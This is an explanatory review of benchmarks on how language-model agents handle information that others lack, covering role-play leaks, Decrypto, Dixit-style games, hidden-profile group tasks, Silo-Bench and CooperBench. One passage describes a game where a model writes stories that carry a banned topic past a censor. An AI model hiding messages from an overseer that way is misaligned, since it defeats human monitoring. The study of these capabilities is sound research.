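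The 11 open-weight models averaged 67 points for foreign speech and 72 for unheard speech. No model was below 45 on either, so the averages don't come from a few bad cases. Qwen3.5-9B, speaking for a character out of earshot, said, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church." Asked directly, the same model correctly answered that the character hadn't heard it. Ten of the 11 models were right about the language barrier in at least 87% of scenes, and nine were right about hearing at least that often. The other two, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, often misread the hearing flag, which explains part of their leak. Sometimes a model stated the boundary and immediately broke it, as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

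Models used the hidden fact even when the companion didn't ask for it. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, 53 when it asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when it asked what to do next. Larger models within a family did not do better. Net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 83 in the one with nine billion parameters. The smallest models may have scored lower because they are worse at using anything in their input.

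Zhang and Ackerman both found models that can state who knows what but then act against it, probably for different reasons. Ackerman's stronger models did well once they had a list of what each player knew, so their difficulty was in working out the list while choosing a move. Zhang's models already had the equivalent of that list, since the scene's record said what the character could hear. They had to hold back information in their input, and most of them didn't. The models that Jung and colleagues tested had the same trouble with labelled stories. An agent like A could fail in either way, because it has to work out what B has seen without being given a list, and then use the answer when it writes.

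### From speech to action

In 96 scenes with characters invented for the test, net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for hidden actions and 72 for private messages. The wording of the record mattered here too. Flagging whether the character could perceive each event led to much less leakage than listing who had perceived it, except for private messages, where the difference was only 3 points. Net use was still between 51 and 71 points after four neutral exchanges, while the event remained in the model's input.

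Zhang also had four of the models choose which of two places the character would search. Switching the hidden fact from one place to the other raised the share of choices for the new place by 49 to 63 percentage points, depending on how the fact was hidden. The character tended to search where the glove was, despite having no way of knowing its location. This seems the most important result for agents because the hidden fact affected a decision, whereas a slip in conversation might just reflect a model's habit of mentioning whatever is interesting in its input.

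### The stronger models and what still moves them

Most proprietary models leaked little of what their character wasn't supposed to know. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in all the main conditions, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. All five used the information in about 99% of the control scenes, where the character was allowed to have it, so they didn't avoid leaks by saying nothing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with up to 36 points at low reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71 points of foreign speech and 78 of unheard speech, about as much as the small ones. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Something in how the proprietary developers train their models may explain it, but the study doesn't identify what.

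Higher reasoning effort nearly stopped Sonnet 5.5 from using foreign speech, and it didn't make the model less likely to share what the character did know. Letting the open-weight models think first gave mixed results. Qwen3.8-27B's net use of unheard speech fell from 73 points to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's use of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89, and in one case its reasoning included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but its reply still gave away where the wallet was. Averaged over seven models, thinking made no difference to the use of foreign speech and reduced the use of unheard speech by about 9 points. This fits the mixed evidence from the question-and-answer tests.

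Changing the input format could make a safe model unsafe. Zhang took a prompt under which some models were safe and swapped in four features from the prompt used earlier: the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene's record and the companion's question. With all four changed, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from at most 9 points to between 67 and 100. For Gemma the trigger was mainly the layout, while for Qwen it was the character description. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

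None of these features changes what the character can hear. So a developer who finds no leak when testing an agent with one prompt hasn't learned much about the next prompt, at least for models like Gemma. The results for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 are much more reassuring. However, Zhang ran each condition only once on the proprietary models, and the scenes are short and contain a single hidden fact.

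### Giving the model only what the character observes

The most reliable remedy in the study uses software to rewrite the scene before the model reads it, so the model doesn't have to decide what each character can access. The software has a record of that access. It keeps the events a character can access and replaces the others with whatever the character could still observe. For example, Alex hiding a glove becomes "Alex appears to put something away." Across the open-weight models, this reduced average net use from 61 points to zero. The models used permitted information as often as before, and the hidden fact no longer affected where the characters searched.

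Removing the event entirely also stopped the leak, but the character then lost knowledge it should have had. In tests on four models, characters mentioned the visible part of the event in 32% of replies when the software had deleted the event, and in every reply when the software had rewritten it. The difference would matter to a supplier's agent that can see a payment hasn't arrived but can't see the customer's internal fault report.

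Where no such record exists, Zhang suggests having the model list what the character can perceive, then answer from that list. This reduced net use by about 65%, but it depended on the model keeping hidden facts out of the list. GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

The filter only partly transfers to agents. In a game, one program holds the whole scene and can determine who sees what. When agents A and B belong to different companies, no program holds both of their context windows. A's software could use its log of what A has sent to B to approximate B's view, but it would miss anything B learned elsewhere.

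### A character is not a counterpart

Zhang's scenes contain no second agent with its own context window, so the leak shows that hidden content affects how a character behaves, not that the model believes someone else knows that content.

The leak isn't even clear evidence for the omission in the payment example. A model that puts whatever it has read into its replies would probably mention the fault to B, and might mention some things A's operator would rather keep private. On this evidence, the open-weight models say too much, as most of the models in Ackerman's game did when they couldn't reason first.

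Zhang's results on where a character would search are more relevant to the second half of the example, in which A has to interpret B's suspension of deliveries. A could judge what a well-meaning B would do by imagining B's position and producing B's next move, which is close to what Zhang's models did when they chose for the character. If the fault report influences that imagined move, A will expect B to wait patiently for the money, and a suspension will look hostile. This is an inference, because none of Zhang's models predicted the behaviour of a separate agent. A test based on the word game Decrypto comes closer to that situation, because it has a model predict the guesses of an opponent who lacks its secret words.

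## Word games in which a partner or rival lacks the speaker's information

In a word game, the rules fix what each player can see, and the score shows whether a speaker judged a listener's knowledge correctly. In the board game Decrypto, a player passes a code to a teammate while an opponent listens. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, turned it into a test for language models with three players, each with its own context window.

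### A turn of Decrypto

Alice and Bob are teammates who can both see four numbered keywords that their opponent, Eve, can't see. In one game, the keywords were (1) hill, (2) library, (3) material and (4) marriage. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit. On the first turn, the code was 1-4-3, and a model playing Alice gave the hints "slope", "wedding" and "fabric". Bob and Eve then guess the code separately. Bob only has to match each hint to a keyword. Eve might suspect that "wedding" stands for something like marriage, but she doesn't know that marriage is number 4, so on the first turn all 24 possible codes are equally likely to her.

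After the guesses, everyone learns the code. Eve now knows that "slope" went with digit 1, so if Alice later hints "valley", Eve will probably guess 1. Eve wins if she guesses two codes or Bob gets two wrong, and Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob, who has the keywords, but unclear to Eve, who has only the earlier hints.

Good hints depend on what the audience knows. Lupu and colleagues gave their readers a puzzle with the keywords star, jazz, thunder and plane and the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". "Two" is for plane, since a geometric plane has two dimensions, "clone" is for star, since both are things programmers do on the code-sharing site GitHub, and "AC/DC" is for thunder, since one of the band's best-known songs is "Thunderstruck". The researchers chose these hints assuming that their readers knew some mathematics and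 were familiar with GitHub.

### Predicting Eve's guess

After Alice gives her hints, the researchers ask the model playing her to predict Eve's guess. They record how often the prediction matches Eve's actual guess and how often the model predicts an interception, meaning that Eve guesses the code correctly. A model that predicts too few interceptions is overlooking something Eve knows, while one that predicts an interception on nearly every turn is reasoning as if Eve had the keywords.

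Eve intercepted the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn. The others included OpenAI's o1 with high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, both newer than Llama. Even so, Llama was the least accurate at predicting what Eve would guess.

The scoring explains this odd combination. A model that always predicts the correct code is right whenever Eve intercepts, which gives it an accuracy of about 52% without any reasoning about Eve. The scoring also weakens the case against the other models, because they had to name a single guess and couldn't give a probability. After a few turns of hints, the correct code is often the likeliest single guess, so a forecaster who knew that Eve lacked the keywords might still name it most of the time. The first turn is a much better test, because Eve then has only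 one chance in 24 of guessing the code, and the models predicted an interception there too.

The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. In the game above, the prompt asked the model to think about what information the interceptor had. Claude 3.7 began by listing what the interceptor knew, starting with the four keywords. It then matched each hint to its keyword and predicted 1-4-3. o1 also reasoned that the interceptor would connect the hints to the four keywords. Llama wrote a rambling analysis, concluded that the interceptor's guess would probably be random, and predicted 2-3-4.

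Lupu and colleagues also tried a prompt saying that Eve did not know the keywords, or even the set of words they came from. o1 repeated this in its reasoning, but then argued that Eve would see "mound", "union" and "fabric", think of hill, marriage and material, and turn these into 1-4-3 "in some consistent numbering system". Eve might have guessed the words, but she couldn't have known their numbers. Similarly, in the payment example, agent A might be told that B hasn't seen the fault report and still expect B to act on it. The paper illustrates the failure with one transcript, so it's unclear how often a reminder like this would help.

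### Hints that ignore Eve

Lupu and colleagues argue that the models fail twice, because an Alice who expects Eve to guess the code should have chosen different hints. Their model of the game helps to show what such an Alice would do. Let $p$ be the probability that a listener with the keywords reads the hints correctly, and $r$ the probability that Eve does. The value of a set of hints to Alice is

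$$U = \beta \log p + \varepsilon \log(1-r),$$

where $\beta$ is the importance of avoiding a miscommunication on that turn and $\varepsilon$ the importance of avoiding an interception. The best hints have a high $p$ and a low $r$. But if Alice thinks that Eve has the keywords, she must think that $r=p$, and no hint can help Bob without helping Eve equally. With $\beta=\varepsilon$, the value is then highest at $p=0.5$. An Alice who acted on this belief would deliberately give hints that Bob misread half the time.

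Lupu and colleagues conclude that models often ignore the cost of interception when they choose hints. For "honey", "population" and "equipment", Llama 3.1-70B gave the hints "nectar", "community" and "hardware". In another game, the rival, Eve, had already intercepted one code and needed only one more to win. Llama 3.1-8B had earlier used "steed", "charger" and "mount" as hints for "horse", and now it gave "beast". It considered its earlier hints only to avoid repeating them, although Eve could read them too.

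Alice's prediction that Eve knows the keywords probably didn't guide her hints, because the researchers asked for it only after she had written them and removed the question and answer from her context window before the next turn. A model may make a bad prediction about its counterpart when asked and make no prediction at all when it writes. Making no prediction could matter more for an agent like A, which nobody prompts to think about its supplier.

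### Older models, newer models and a box of sweets

The paper's most surprising result is that newer reasoning models did worse than an older one. Lupu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may have taught the newer models always to give a definite answer, and Eve's first guess doesn't have one. If so, the error is partly a habit of solving whatever puzzle is in the prompt. The comparison also rests on a single older model, Llama 3.1-70B, because Llama 3.1-8B couldn't understand the question. Claude 3.7 didn't lack skill at the game itself. It was the best model at decoding hints written by people and one of the two best at intercepting them.

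A second experiment adapts a test in which children see a box of Smarties, open it and find pencils. Psychologists then ask what the child had thought was inside and what another child would think. In the Decrypto version, the keywords stand in for the pencils. From the second turn on, the model playing Eve answers three separate prompts. In the first, it guesses the keywords. The other two reveal the keywords, and the model then says what it had thought they were in the second prompt and what a second interceptor would have thought before the reveal in the third. The experiment counts only turns on which the first guess was wrong.

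A model passes the weak version of the test if it doesn't give the true keywords as the earlier belief, and the strong version if it reproduces its own wrong guess exactly. Most models did well on the weak version, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead of the newer ones, but none scored above 10% on the strong version. Because the strong version requires four matching words, failing it shows inconsistency more than any belief about what others know.

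The weak result conflicts with the idea that models generally assume other players know everything in the model's own context window. The second interceptor lacked the keywords, which were in the model's window, and most models didn't assume that player knew them. The wording of the question may explain the difference. Asking what somebody would have thought before a reveal makes it plain that they didn't know, whereas asking for Eve's guess makes it easy for the model to solve the code itself and report the answer as hers.

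The paper names only models from early 2025 or before, and there seem to be no results from this perspective-taking test for newer ones. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still reports that reasoning models do worse, without naming them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the 2025 finding. *ToM2Vec* (2026), which has a model generate a compact representation of its partner's likely reasoning before it acts, uses Decrypto for a different purpose. It runs 1,000 samples in which a decoder and an interceptor try to recover the code. The newest proprietary models leaked very little in Zhang's role-play scenes, so the 2025 results could well be out of date.

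### Stories that only some players have read

Visual Allusions, one of the games in *Beneath the Surface*, follows the rules of the board game Dixit. Each player holds a hand of surreal pictures. The storyteller secretly chooses one and writes a clue, the others each add a card from their own hands that might fit, and everyone but the storyteller votes on which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores three points if some but not all of the others find the card, and nothing otherwise, so a reference that only one other player understands is ideal.

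In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same short stories in their context windows and played against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not have them. In one version, the prompt told the two models that they shared the stories and could use them to communicate. In the other, each model's prompt described them as stories it loved, but said they were niche and other players might not know them. All players could remember the last three rounds, so a model could in principle work out that another player understood its references.

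| Model | Did the prompt say who else had the stories? | Clues that referred to a story | Reasoning that showed awareness of the sharing | Average points as storyteller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Gemini's second row is close to a direct test of whether private context gets into messages unexamined. Gemini had the stories in its window and had been told in the prompt that others might not know them. It still used them in five out of six clues, and almost never showed any sign of having worked out that another player had them. The researchers think the stories influenced Gemini's clues without the model realising why they might be useful. If A wrote to B in the same way, its message would be full of references to things B had never seen. GPT-5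 used the stories far less when nobody told it that they were shared, so this behaviour isn't common to all models.

There are several reasons not to read too much into the 83%. The game rewards clues that only some players understand, so a storyteller might choose a niche reference because most players won't get it. Such a model would be right about what the others don't know, yet it would count as unaware, because the measure is based on signs that the model had inferred that someone shared the stories. To count the references, the researchers also had each model name any stories its clue referred to, which may have encouraged it to use one. The awareness figures come from the models' reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reached its clue, and for GPT-5 the researchers could see only a summary of that reasoning.

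The comparison also lacks a condition in which only Gemini had the stories. Gemini's references weren't mistakes in this game, since GPT-5 had read the same stories, and Gemini scored slightly more points as storyteller when it didn't know the stories were shared. Showing that Gemini projects its own context would require a reader who lacks the stories and a task that depends on that reader understanding the references.

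### Clues that everyone understands

Most of the evidence from Visual Allusions points away from an illusion of transparency. In a tournament of 100 four-player games without stories, models usually wrote clues that every other player solved. The rate was lowest for the small open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, at 52%, and was 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% for GPT-5. Between 1% and 8% of clues were solved by nobody. When GPT-5 held a card showing a dragon with several heads, it wrote "Too many heads of department", and everyone found the card.

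These models wrote clues as if their readers needed more help than they did, even though the prompt told them not to be too obvious. A storyteller who overestimated what the other players could work out would make the opposite mistake. It would think its clues were too easy, make them harder, and often lose everyone. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all gave obvious clues more than 90% of the time in three-player games against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Remembering the last three rounds didn't help much, with rates of 90% for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76% for Claude.

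When two copies of a model knew that they had the same stories, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50% for the strongest models, but these models still scored only about half the maximum as storytellers. In one successful round, Gemini 2.5 Pro held a picture of a turkey and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories.

*Beneath the Surface* includes a harder version of the same problem, in which a model plays an author who writes up to ten stories under a censor. In each story, a critic has to recognise a banned topic while the censor sees praise of an approved one. The critic can read all of the author's earlier stories, whereas the censor has the author's official profile and a record of its own past verdicts. The prompt explains this to the author. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 2.2 successes per game, compared with 0.4 for a control author that wrote only propaganda.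 The models often made the banned topic so plain that the censor recognised it too. GPT-5's few successes came when it stopped writing stories and produced bland official manuals, which the critic read as parody.

This is somewhat reassuring about the missed payment. If A writes to B about the payment at all, a habit of spelling things out makes it likely that the message will mention the fault. But a storyteller has to write a clue, so we can't learn from this game, or from Ackerman's, whether A would write at all. The voting also makes the clues look clearer than they might otherwise, because players can't vote for their own cards, which leaves each voter in a four-player game only three pictures to pick from. When a payment doesn't arrive, B has no such short list of explanations.

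There was no human comparison in these games, and the researchers note that newer models have come out since they ran them.

### Copies of one model

In many of these games, the speaker's partner was a copy of the speaker, so it would be partly correct to assume that the partner made the same associations. Lupu and colleagues show this with two simple programs that play Decrypto using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. One program uses GloVe embeddings and the other uses Word2Vec embeddings. When a program plays Alice, it picks each hint at random from the $K$ words most similar to the keyword, leaving out any that are closer to another keyword. When it plays Bob, it matches each hint to the most similar keyword.

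If Alice and Bob use the same embeddings, Bob is always right, because Alice has already checked that each hint is closest to its own keyword. They can therefore raise $K$ to make the hints more obscure and defeat Eve without confusing Bob. With different embeddings, they still play well at $K=16$, but once $K$ is above 128, most games end because Bob has misread the hints. Even at $K=50$, GloVe's least similar hint for "fire" is "oil", which isn't among the 1,000 words that Word2Vec puts closest to "fire". Each program chooses or interprets hints as if its partner associated words the same way, which is only true when they share embeddings. Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval describe a similar weakness in earlier programs for another word game, Codenames, which relied on embeddings and did poorly with partners that worked differently.

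Two copies of the same language model should have some of the same advantage, but Lupu and colleagues found that they coordinated no better than pairs of different models. In one game between two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, Alice gave "biology" as a hint for "cell" and Bob matched it to "mother". In Attuned, another game from *Beneath the Surface*, a sender sees a secret point on a scale, such as ephemeral to permanent, and tries to write a clue that will bring its teammate's guess closer to that point than the opposing team's. The teammate was always a copy of the sender with the same stories, yet senders succeeded in only 29% to 37% of rounds. Most errors seemed to come from senders misjudging how the teammate would read the clue.

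Different language models may have learned similar associations from overlapping text, in which case pairing a model with its own copy would add little. Models did worse than people, however, when their partner was human. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between human pairs and a model playing Eve, then replayed them with models in Bob's seat. The human Bobs collected 11 of a possible 20 miscommunication tokens, compared with about 13 for Claude 3.7, 17 for GPT-4o and 19 for Llama 3.1-70B.

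Copies of a model share their training, but B still wouldn't have read the fault report if it ran on the same model as A. If A sent B an obscure error code, a copy might recognise it from training and work out that there had been a fault, while a different model or a human clerk would see a meaningless string. A developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself could therefore miss messages that are too cryptic for anyone else.

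## Cooperative tasks with the facts divided among agents

Group decisions in which each agent holds part of the evidence resemble agent A's situation more closely than a word game does. The agents choose what to mention, just as A could keep quiet about the fault, whereas the game's storyteller has to give a clue. Psychologists have used such group tasks since 1985, when Stasser and Titus showed that groups of people neglect information that only one member has.

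### A hidden profile

The usual design, called a hidden profile, gives some facts to every member of a group and each of the other facts to only one member. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the members pool their unshared facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks for groups of language-model agents.

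In one task, four community leaders choose where to evacuate a village. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, where the only shelter is a school without privacy. Each leader then has one fact that the others lack:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
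- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. No single fact rules out either route. The leader who knows about the fire doesn't know where the truck is, and the leader who knows where the truck was going has no reason to think it got stuck.

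The agents vote, discuss the options in turns and vote again. Nobody tells them that their facts differ, just as nobody tells A that B hasn't seen the fault report.

### How much discussion recovers

Li and colleagues first gave three tasks to GPT-4.1 agents and to 96 people in groups of four. The people chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for a correct answer. The table shows the share who chose the right option.

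| | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

The agents were better than people at working out the answer when they had all the facts, but worse at reaching it through discussion. Discussion closed about 31% of the gap between the first and last columns for the agents, and about 54% for people. People also fell well short of what they could do with all the facts, so the two groups differ in degree.

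Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, agents averaged 30.1% after discussion, against 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well alone didn't reliably do well in groups. For example, the GPT-5 models did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. The leading models tested came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

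Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. Li and colleagues see this as a warning to developers who add agents to bring in more information. Some of the decline would occur even if each agent behaved the same way, because larger groups have more facts to mention. If each agent independently mentions its own fact 70% of the time, all the facts come out in 34% of discussions with three agents, 24% with four and 8% with seven.

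### Why the facts stay unsaid

The transcripts provide little evidence of whether unmentioned facts were the problem. Li and colleagues quote an agent from one of the stronger models telling another, "Your point about the dam is new to me", and one from a weaker model saying, "I agree—let's choose East Town", before the hidden facts had come out. The researchers don't count how many facts went unmentioned. Their best evidence that silence was the problem comes from changing the discussion on 18 of the tasks.

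| Model | Ordinary discussion | Another agent summarises each round | Agents must each give one or two facts and an objection | Software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 24% | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 71% | 73% | 98% |

The last column shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. The size of the improvement is less certain because the starting score of 17% is surprisingly low for 18 tasks that the researchers mostly chose at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55% on the full benchmark.

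The agents may have stayed silent because they assumed the others already knew their facts. On the three original tasks, telling them that they held different information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 37%. Telling them to share everything raised it to 47%, still far below the 73% they reached when they had all the facts. So a false assumption may explain some of the silence, but correcting it leaves most of the gap.

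The correction was fairly weak, though. In the evacuation task, an agent has eight facts, and only one is unique to it. An agent that learns the others have different information still doesn't know which of its eight facts they lack. To be sure of sharing the unique one, it would have to list all eight, but the standard prompt includes an instruction to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent that follows this instruction has to choose which facts to mention, and it is unlikely to choose a blocked supply truck when discussing evacuation routes.

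The task design also makes agents very likely to misjudge which facts are relevant. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the tasks, and its instructions required that the wrong option still look best when any one hidden fact was added to the shared ones. An agent that mentions only what supports its current choice will therefore tend to leave out its unique fact, whatever it believes about the other agents. The results in the fourth column of the table fit this account. In that condition, each agent had to give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and the hidden facts count against that option. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 80%, though nobody told the agents that their information differed.

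Early agreement also affected accuracy for some models. Prompting one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23% to 49%, but the same change lowered accuracy from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chance alone can explain some neglect of unique facts. If each of four agents has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it holds, a fact they all hold comes up 76% of the time, while a fact held by one comes up 30% of the time.

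HiddenBench therefore shows that a false assumption of shared knowledge can't easily explain all of the silence, but it doesn't show how much the assumption does explain. Measuring that would require the second condition of the test described earlier, in which an agent learns that the others already have its particular fact.

### Failures to send and failures to use

Distinguishing between sufficiency, selection and utilization helps to sort these results. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* tests each on synthetic tasks simple enough that the best possible prediction can be computed exactly.

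Sufficiency concerns the message format. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one arrived, and each type is equally likely. If the agents exchange only their estimates of whether the two match, both say 50%, and they learn nothing. The paper measures the loss as

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U),$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest expected error (log loss, which punishes confident mistakes most), $P^*$ stands for the agents' exact probability estimates and $U$ for everything they observed. For the connectors, the loss is $\log 2 - 0 \approx 0.69$, which is as bad as knowing nothing. In a fuller version with capacity and temperature requirements, combining the estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. If A told B only that payment this week was 70% likely, A would be honest and B would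 still have no idea that there was a fault.

In the selection task, one agent holds an error code and the other holds a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions. If the agent with the code sends it first, the other needs to return only one entry. With a limit of 64 tokens per message exchange, two Qwen models got all 100 cases right this way, compared with 74 when the manual holder had to send entries without knowing the code.

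In 32 of 50 lookups with the small model Gemma-4-E4B, the agent that held the code didn't send it. Gemma answered 35 of the 50 correctly, about what we would expect if it was right whenever the code arrived and otherwise guessed. The question was about the code, so its relevance can't have been hard to judge. Poor wording doesn't explain the omissions either, because the agents chose facts from a list and software copied out the values. Gemma may have acted as if the agent with the manual already knew the code, or it may have handled the procedure badly, as it did elsewhere when it produced invalid answers. Every case also has a version in which both agents see the code, which could help to settle this. Gemma sent the code 36% of the time when its partner lacked it ($e_0$ in the earlier notation). A similar rate when both agents see the code ($e_1$) would fit a false assumption, but it would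 also fit poor handling of the procedure.

Utilization failures were rarer in these tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B received a compressed manual of 1,024 entries in full, it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason.

In these terms, the failures in HiddenBench are mostly failures of selection. Agents could have stated the facts in free text, and they used the facts well once software had sent them. The two-sentence limit may make any one message slightly insufficient, but agents had up to 20 rounds to make up for it. As with A's silence, though, calling these failures of selection doesn't identify their cause.

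### Answering before the facts are in

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting it, among 2 to 100 agents. Each agent gets an equal share of the data, and the prompt tells them all that no single agent has enough information to solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three open-weight models tested, averaged 36.9% success, and its success rate fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100. A single agent with all the data did much better than a team on the same problem. On problems sized for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B scored 97% alone and 82% as a pair at the simplest level, and 80% alone and 41% as a pair at the hardest.

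The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find a maximum, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which collected the results although nobody had appointed it. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate competently and often obtain enough information, but then fail to combine it.

Their failure counts only partly support this. Of the roughly 300 runs they classified, 153 succeeded. In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 90, the agents submitted different answers. In 86, an agent received all the data it needed but still computed the wrong result, such as 619 instead of 620. The categories overlap. The 86 runs are solid evidence of failed integration, but the most common problem was answering too early. In one run, an agent submitted after contacting 28 of 100 agents and gave 208 when the answer was 114.

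Liu and colleagues also argue from partial scores. On the simplest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for answers close to correct and 62% for exact ones, which they take as a sign that the agents held nearly all the information. But an agent can get close to the right average with numbers from only most of the group, so a close answer doesn't show that it had received all the data.

Silo-Bench wasn't designed to detect a false assumption of shared knowledge, and it can't. Its logs record what each agent had received when it answered, not what a sender thought the others already had. It does rule out some rival explanations better than HiddenBench does, because every number obviously matters when the task is to add up a list, and the prompt explicitly tells agents that the data are split. Agents still answered early, which looks more like treating their own window as complete, as DeepSeek-R1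 did in Ackerman's game, than like overestimating what others know. The effect on the group can be similar, because an agent takes no further part once it submits an answer, and the others never receive any data it hasn't sent.

### Two programmers and one function

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work closer to what companies use them for. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source software libraries. Two coding agents each get a description of one new feature and can't see the other's. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but most pairs of features touch the same lines of code.

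The paper reports a success rate of about 25% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though its detailed counts give 28% and 26%. When one agent built both features, the rates were 48% and 47%. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but GPT-5's success rate was 27.9% whether or not it could send them. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, much of it repetitive.

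To find out why, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 42% to expectation, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to communication problems, such as unanswered questions. The expectation category covers cases in which one agent has clearly said what it is doing and its partner carries on as if it hadn't. Despite the category's name, this is the opposite of the error this report is about. The partner had the information, so in the framework's terms these are failures of utilization.

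One exchange, also reproduced in Stanford HAI's article for general readers, *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), shows how blatant this can be. One agent warned its partner not to add a particular data type, because that would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that type. The partner had also been told that the pattern for the type must include curly braces, but the version in the merged code left them out.

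The longest case study is harder to classify. Two agents were extending a function that groups items in lists. The first was adding an option, off by default, to make grouping case-sensitive. The second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included both options in its version and told its partner that case sensitivity was on by default. Neither agent corrected this, and the merged code failed.

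Only the first agent's instructions specified the default, so this fact was private context. Khatua and colleagues are unclear about whether the agent shared it. They write in one passage that the first agent mentioned that the default should match an existing filter, and in another that the agents never discussed the value. If the first agent didn't share the fact, it may have assumed that its partner knew. But the partner's report then showed that the partner didn't know, which should have corrected the assumption. The first agent may have overlooked the report or already finished its work.

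Another possible explanation is that the agents did what the prompt stressed. The prompt included several instructions to give exact line ranges and prevent merge conflicts, but none about agreeing on values.

CooperBench therefore can't isolate the false assumption. Its count of communication errors, made by a model, deliberately excludes confusion about what a partner on a separate copy could see. Khatua and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, a cause that doesn't involve overestimating a partner's knowledge. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, such as a partner's report about code on another machine, so an agent may discount the report and plan as if the work didn't exist.

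The same discounting could affect the payment example. Even if A wrote to B about the fault, B couldn't inspect A's payment system, and a supplier has good reason to doubt a customer who blames the software.

### Compliance or egocentrism

Some researchers doubt that the human illusion is the right comparison for agents. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents on four puzzles adapted from psychology. They report that where people rely too much on their own point of view (egocentric bias), the agents were too compliant. If that is right, the typical agent gives too much weight to what its partner says and too little to what only it can see.

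The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of conversations overall, but the rates for the four puzzles were very different.

| Puzzle | What the agents can see | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | One sees a target sequence of abstract symbols, and the other has to reproduce it | 34% |
| Map Task | One sees the map, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% |
| Grid Coordination | Both see the same grid, but each can place only one type of mark | 73% |
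| Scene Comparison | Each sees a slightly different picture, and they look for the differences | 80% |

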